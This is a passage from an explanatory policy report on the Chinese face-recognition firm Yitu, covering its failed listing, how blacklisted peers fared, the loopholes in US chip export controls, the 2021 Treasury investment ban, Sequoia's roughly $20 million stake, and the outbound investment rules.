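Yitu's costs were enough to worry a cautious regulator even without US export controls. Fu calculated that Yitu spent 41.7% of its revenue on sales, against about 15% at Megvii and 10% at Hikvision. Yitu admitted in its prospectus that it did not dominate any field. Its three main rivals were competing for the same government customers, and camera makers were entering the market. According to Bloomberg's sources, concern about profitability had already led Yitu to cut staff and sell some of its health care businesses to a competitor. People in the industry told Momentum Asia that Yitu planned to lay off 70% of its staff, but this is hearsay.

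Chinese regulators' scrutiny of a company with heavy losses therefore explains the failure better than sanctions do. The blacklisting may have made the regulators more cautious, but the same thing happened to Unisound and Royole, which were not blacklisted. The Treasury's investment ban cannot explain the withdrawal, because it came almost six months later.

### What happened to Yitu's peers

Several blacklisted companies did reach the stock market and now publish accounts. SenseTime (2026) reported record revenue of more than 5 billion yuan for 2025, up 33%, while its net loss shrank by 59%. Its computer vision business made a profit for the first time. SenseTime has also moved towards Chinese hardware, working with more than a dozen chip makers, including Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon, and it plans to adapt its software to more domestic chips.

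Intellifusion, a Shenzhen company that Commerce blacklisted in 2020, seems to have done even better, with revenue up 46% to 1.339 billion yuan in 2025. 天职国际's *关于深圳云天励飞技术股份有限公司2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复* (2026), the auditor's answers to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, reports that about 495 million yuan came from renting computing power to a single customer and another 578 million from modules for earphones and smartwatches, together 80% of revenue. The part of the business most like Yitu's, sales to the sector that includes city management, traffic and public bodies, fell by 31% to 174 million yuan. The company blamed fierce competition and said it was deliberately scaling that business back.

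Intellifusion's accounts are therefore weak evidence that a surveillance company can thrive on the blacklist, but they are more useful as evidence about access to hardware. Intellifusion bought servers worth about 1.2 billion yuan in 2023 and 2024 to rent out, all from sellers inside China, and in 2025 its processors were in use 99.84% of the time. It asked the exchange for permission to keep the processor models secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the computing power is American. Its own inference chips and related modules brought in only 24 million yuan. According to Li in *Lisuan, Intellifusion unveil SMIC-based GPUs and NPUs to anchor China's AI stack*, SMIC makes the newer chips, so a blacklisted company can now get such chips made in mainland China.

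People who say the Entity List designation failed often point to growth like this, but one problem is survivorship bias. Companies that publish annual accounts are mostly the ones that were healthy enough to reach the stock market, and those that shrank, merged or gave up are left out. Yitu is missing from the comparison because its attempt to list on the stock market failed.

The other problem is that nobody can know how these companies would have done without the blacklisting. If SenseTime would have grown by 50% in 2025 with free access to American chips, then its growth of 33% would be a sign of real damage. Huawei's revenue growth of 18% in 2019, the year it was blacklisted, is hard to interpret for the same reason. A sound test would compare blacklisted companies with similar ones that stayed off the list, before and after 2019. This is hard in Chinese face recognition because Washington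 blacklisted all four market leaders within eight months, leaving few comparable companies off the list.

### From listing companies to controlling a country's chips

A blacklisted company can still get American chips if a reseller can buy them and pass them on. In October 2022 Washington began to limit sales of advanced AI chips to any company in China. Officials wanted to restrict China's ability to obtain such chips and to develop AI and supercomputers for uses that threaten American security and foreign policy, according to a passage quoted in SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise*. That purpose is much closer to holding back Chinese AI than to the complaint about Xinjiang that put Yitu on the Entity List.

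The country-wide controls had the same problems on a larger scale. Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, which fell outside the first limits. Huawei stockpiled chip components before new rules took effect, and TSMC produced more than three million advanced chip dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in breach of American rules, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. In one case, Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reported, TSMC suspended shipments to the Chinese designer Sophgo after researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip matching one that Sophgo had ordered. This was the same problem as with resellers, since Sophgo could order from TSMC and Huawei could not.

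A Chinese company can also use chips that stay in a third country. SenseTime says it has launched a computing cluster in Saudi Arabia. In 2024 American officials and lawmakers scrutinized G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, because of its Chinese connections, and press reports described its investment chief as a Yitu executive. That personal connection is a reason to ask where G42's chips go, but it does not show that any reached Yitu.

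Although the country-wide controls are leaky, they have had an effect. They bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips manufactured abroad, and DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed only 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. CEIAS's *Where China's AI Chip Supply Chain Stands in 2026* concludes that China is still many years from making globally competitive AI chips on its own. Washington has also used these controls in bargaining, as it did the Affiliates Rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of key materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

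The country-wide controls are largely irrelevant to a company like Yitu, though, because they target the chips that developers use to train the most advanced AI models, and a police face search needs far less computing power. QuestCore was a modest chip even in 2019. Buyers who run trained networks on thousands of cameras also care more about cost than top speed, and Chinese chips are competitive on cost. Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computing performance at a third of the price, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Yitu's Entity List entry still covers cheaper American chips that the country-wide controls don't, but it matters less as Chinese foundries learn to make substitutes.

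## The 2021 investment ban and Sequoia's stake in Yitu

The October 2019 blacklisting left Americans free to invest in Yitu. The Treasury restricted some of this investment on December 16, 2021, when it put Yitu Limited and seven other companies on the NS-CMIC List of "Chinese military-industrial complex companies". The other seven included Megvii, CloudWalk and the drone maker DJI. US persons may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on the list.

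The Treasury listed Yitu only on surveillance grounds, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2021). It did not claim that Yitu supplies the Chinese army, although the list's name suggests this. An executive order of June 2021 had extended the ban to surveillance technology companies. The notice names Yitu Limited, a holding company in the Cayman Islands, because that company owns or controls the business in Shanghai.

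### What the ban does

According to OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions*, a set of answers from the Treasury's sanctions office, the ban covers any security that trades on an exchange or over the counter, in any country and any currency. It also covers funds and derivatives that include such a security, however small its share, so an American can't avoid the ban by buying an index fund.

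Banks don't have to block Yitu's money, and Americans can still trade goods and services with the company as far as the export rules allow, so accounts that describe the ban as a full asset freeze are wrong. Anyone who already holds shares in a company covered by the ban has a year to sell them. After that, they may keep the shares and collect dividends but need OFAC's permission to sell.

When the ban took effect on February 14, 2022, it stopped no trading in Yitu's shares because the company's Shanghai listing had failed. The ban's only effect was to prevent Yitu from raising American money through a future public offering.

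The investment ban briefly delayed SenseTime's stock market listing but didn't prevent it. The Treasury added SenseTime Group Limited to the NS-CMIC List on December 10, 2021, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The company was then days away from listing in Hong Kong. It postponed the offer, relaunched it without American buyers and began trading on December 30.

The ban may not have applied to SenseTime's Hong Kong shares, because it covers only companies whose names exactly match the list, and the seller was the parent, SenseTime Group Inc., which was not on it. SenseTime excluded American investors anyway, presumably because the Treasury could have added the parent at any time. In Yitu's case the Treasury did name the parent, so the same question would arise only if the Shanghai subsidiary went public under its own name.

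### Sequoia's $20 million

Yitu's best-known American backer is Sequoia Capital, a Californian venture capital firm. Most public information about its stake comes from *The CCP's Investors*, a February 2024 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The Committee asked five American venture firms to identify their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies, obtained details about some of them, and interviewed senior executives at several firms. It found that the firms had invested at least $3 billion in companies that it linked to human rights abuses, the Chinese military or China's chip ambitions.

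Nearly half of that was a single investment of about $1.4 billion in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The five AI companies that the US government had blacklisted over human rights received about $138 million, less than 5% of the total.

| Company | American investor | Amount | The Committee's short description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellifusion | Walden International | about $66 million | Won a Xinjiang security award |
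| Yitu | Sequoia Capital China | about $20 million | Makes AI chips that increase China's surveillance abilities |
| SenseTime | Qualcomm Ventures | $19 million | Develops face recognition used to track Uyghurs |
| Megvii | GGV Capital | about $18 million | Blacklisted over tracking Uyghurs in Xinjiang |
| DeepGlint | Sequoia Capital China | about $15 million | Works with Xinjiang police and Huawei |

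The description of Yitu is the only one that mentions neither Uyghurs nor Xinjiang. In its longer entry on the company, the Committee cites Mozur's 2019 article for the claim that Chinese police use Yitu's face recognition, and repeats the reasons for the two blacklistings. So the congressional investigation added nothing new on Yitu and the Uyghurs, even with access to some of Sequoia's documents. The Committee also mentions a partnership with the General Hospital of the People's Liberation Army, but this is weak evidence of military work because Yitu also sold medical AI.

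Sequoia Capital China, the firm's Chinese arm, invested about 85 million yuan and $6 million in Yitu, starting in June 2014. To reach the $20 million figure, the Committee converted the yuan at the exchange rate on the date of the first investment, roughly 6.2 to the dollar. That makes the yuan part worth about $13.7 million and the total just under $20 million.

The arithmetic is correct, but about 70% of the money was in yuan, and Sequoia told the Committee that its Chinese arm's yuan funds had no US limited partners. Limited partners are investors, such as university endowments and pension funds, that put money into a venture fund without choosing its investments. If Sequoia is right, American limited partners supplied at most $6 million, and probably less if the dollar fund also had investors from other countries.

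The Committee counted yuan investments anyway, arguing that dollar and yuan funds were "deeply intertwined". It said the funds often shared partners, contacts and a name, so companies gained American expertise and reputation along with the money. It added that some yuan funds raise money from US limited partners, but this was a remark about the industry and doesn't contradict Sequoia.

A better argument for counting the yuan investment is that Sequoia's American and Chinese businesses shared profits, so Americans may have stood to gain from it even if none of them had put money into it. The argument about expertise is plausible for a young company, but the Committee's examples come from firms other than Yitu, such as ByteDance and the chipmaker SMIC.

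Sequoia Capital China, the Chinese arm of an American venture firm, backed Yitu with about $20 million, but it is not fair to say that American pension funds and endowments gave Yitu that amount. The figure excludes Sequoia Capital China's investment in ThinkForce, the start-up that helped develop Yitu's chip.

### What Sequoia could have known

Whether Sequoia should have known better depends a lot on when it invested. The Committee gives only a starting date, June 2014, when Yitu was a two-year-old start-up. The security build-up in Xinjiang that the U.S. Department of the Treasury describes did not begin until 2016. Any money Sequoia put in after Mozur's report of April 2019 would be much harder to defend.

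The evidence about GGV and Megvii is stronger. In an internal memo of November 2018, GGV repeatedly praised Megvii's work for Chinese government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, and did not mention abuse of the technology as a risk. GGV began investing three months later. It told the Committee that it had not been aware of any abuse at the time. The Committee quotes no comparable memo from Sequoia about Yitu.

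Sequoia's defence was that it entered China when US policy encouraged businesses to invest there. The Committee agrees, writing that the US government had hoped closer economic ties would make China more liberal. This is a good defence of Sequoia's position in 2014, but a poor one for keeping the stake after October 2019, when the US government publicly accused Yitu of enabling repression. Sequoia Capital China never exited the dollar investment.

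Sequoia may have had difficulty selling its stake in Yitu. Sequoia Capital China sold its DeepGlint stake in 2023, after that company had gone public. Qualcomm Ventures finished selling its SenseTime shares by November 2022, about a month before the Treasury's deadline. GGV wanted to sell its stake in Megvii, which was still private, but struggled to find buyers. Yitu was also private, and its failed listing probably made its shares harder to sell. A sale would also have done little for people in Xinjiang, since Yitu would have kept the money it had already received.

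In 2023 Sequoia split off its Chinese business, which now operates as HongShan. The Committee called this a step in the right direction because less American expertise would probably reach Chinese companies. But it warned that Americans could still invest in HongShan, and that US investors remained the Chinese arm's largest single source of capital that year.

### The Pentagon's list

In January 2024 the Pentagon put Yitu on the Section 1260H list, which names the companies it identifies as Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The list doesn't give reasons for each company, so it adds no public evidence about Yitu.

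The listing's main direct effect is on the Pentagon's own purchasing, and it doesn't ban investment by itself. Since June 30, 2026, the department has been barred from signing contracts with companies on the list, and from June 2027 it may not buy their products through other suppliers either. Yitu, a Shanghai company that sells face recognition to Chinese police, probably had no such contracts. The Committee wanted Congress to generally prohibit investment in companies on this and several other American lists.

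### Rules on private investment

The 2021 ban did not cover private investment. In August 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, and the Treasury's rule to carry it out took effect on January 2, 2025. The rule bans some investments and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. Officials review individual foreign investments in the United States, but they don't review individual deals under this rule, so investors have to determine for themselves whether a deal is banned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

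The rule bans investment in companies whose AI systems meet certain tests of end use or training compute, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains. Government mass surveillance is one of the banned end uses, and the regulation gives image recognition as an example. Yitu's police platform, Dragonfly Eye, fits that description. Because Yitu is on the Entity List, the rule also bans any investment in it that would otherwise only require notice.

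In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The January 2025 rule stays in force until the Treasury issues new regulations, which are due by March 13, 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe. As of early December 2026, the Treasury's proposal, published on October 22, is open for public comment until December 7.

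The proposal is much broader and would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, whatever its purpose or size. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which has made it impossible to identify advanced models with a single compute threshold. The proposal would also add the Section 1260H list to the lists that turn a notifiable investment into a banned one. This addition would make no difference to Yitu, because the Entity List already has the same effect.

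The proposal would change the reason for keeping Americans from investing in Yitu more than it would change the result. Americans would only need to ask whether Yitu develops AI, not whether its software serves mass surveillance. The export rules had already widened in a similar way. Human rights remain part of the justification, since Congress named surveillance states and human rights abuses among the concerns behind the COINS Act.

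### One pension fund, three transactions

Suppose an American pension fund put $10 million into a $200 million venture fund in 2014, and the venture fund spent $6 million on Yitu. The pension fund owns 5% of the venture fund, so its share of the Yitu stake cost $300,000. No American rule requires the pension fund to give up that share, because the 2021 ban covers only publicly traded securities and the outbound investment rules cover only new transactions.

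If Yitu listed in Hong Kong, the 2021 ban would prohibit the pension fund from buying its shares. The outbound rule would not block the purchase because it has an exception for publicly traded securities, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* notes.

The ban does not directly cover private stakes, but a listing could block the sale of the 2014 stake. Venture funds usually sell their shares when a company goes public, but the one-year period for selling Yitu's securities ended on December 16, 2022. Even if the venture fund is foreign, OFAC objects to sales for the ultimate benefit of a US person, which could include the pension fund. The venture fund would probably need permission to sell, at least on the pension fund's behalf.

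A new private investment in Yitu today would break the outbound rule. Before January 2025 it would have been legal, even though Yitu had been on the Entity List for more than five years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the rule also covers new money the pension fund puts into a foreign venture fund if the pension fund knows that the venture fund is likely to invest in a Chinese company. That condition will often be hard to apply, because venture funds raise money before they choose their investments.

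### Should Washington limit such investment?

Yitu's history is a good argument for rules that cover a whole sector. Venture firms invest early, and Sequoia first invested in Yitu five years before the US government blacklisted it, so a ban on investing in blacklisted companies could not have stopped that investment. The Committee argued more generally that some companies don't set out to take part in abuses but begin to do so as they gain funding. It also considered blocking exports to a company while letting Americans finance its successors inconsistent.

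Supporters also make a security argument. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities just as technology transfer can (quoted in Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

However, American money may be easy to replace. Most of Sequoia Capital China's investment in Yitu was already in yuan, and SenseTime completed its Hong Kong listing without American buyers. According to a study the Committee itself cites, yuan funds now hold the vast majority of Chinese venture capital, although foreign funds supplied the original money and expertise. An American ban would probably have hurt a start-up like Yitu more in 2014 than it would today.

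Rhodium Group reports concern that broad limits would shut out American companies while European and other foreign rivals could keep investing, especially in biotechnology. It expects Washington to press its trading partners for similar rules. A ban on investment in all Chinese AI companies would also stop Americans from backing those with no ties to the police or military. The Treasury kept the current rule narrow to avoid unintended effects on the wider economy.

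As with the export blacklisting, much depends on the aim. Whether Chinese investors can replace American ones matters a great deal if the aim is to weaken Yitu. It matters much less if the aim is to keep American savers from profiting from repression, and a ban limited to surveillance companies would mostly achieve that without covering every Chinese company that develops AI.
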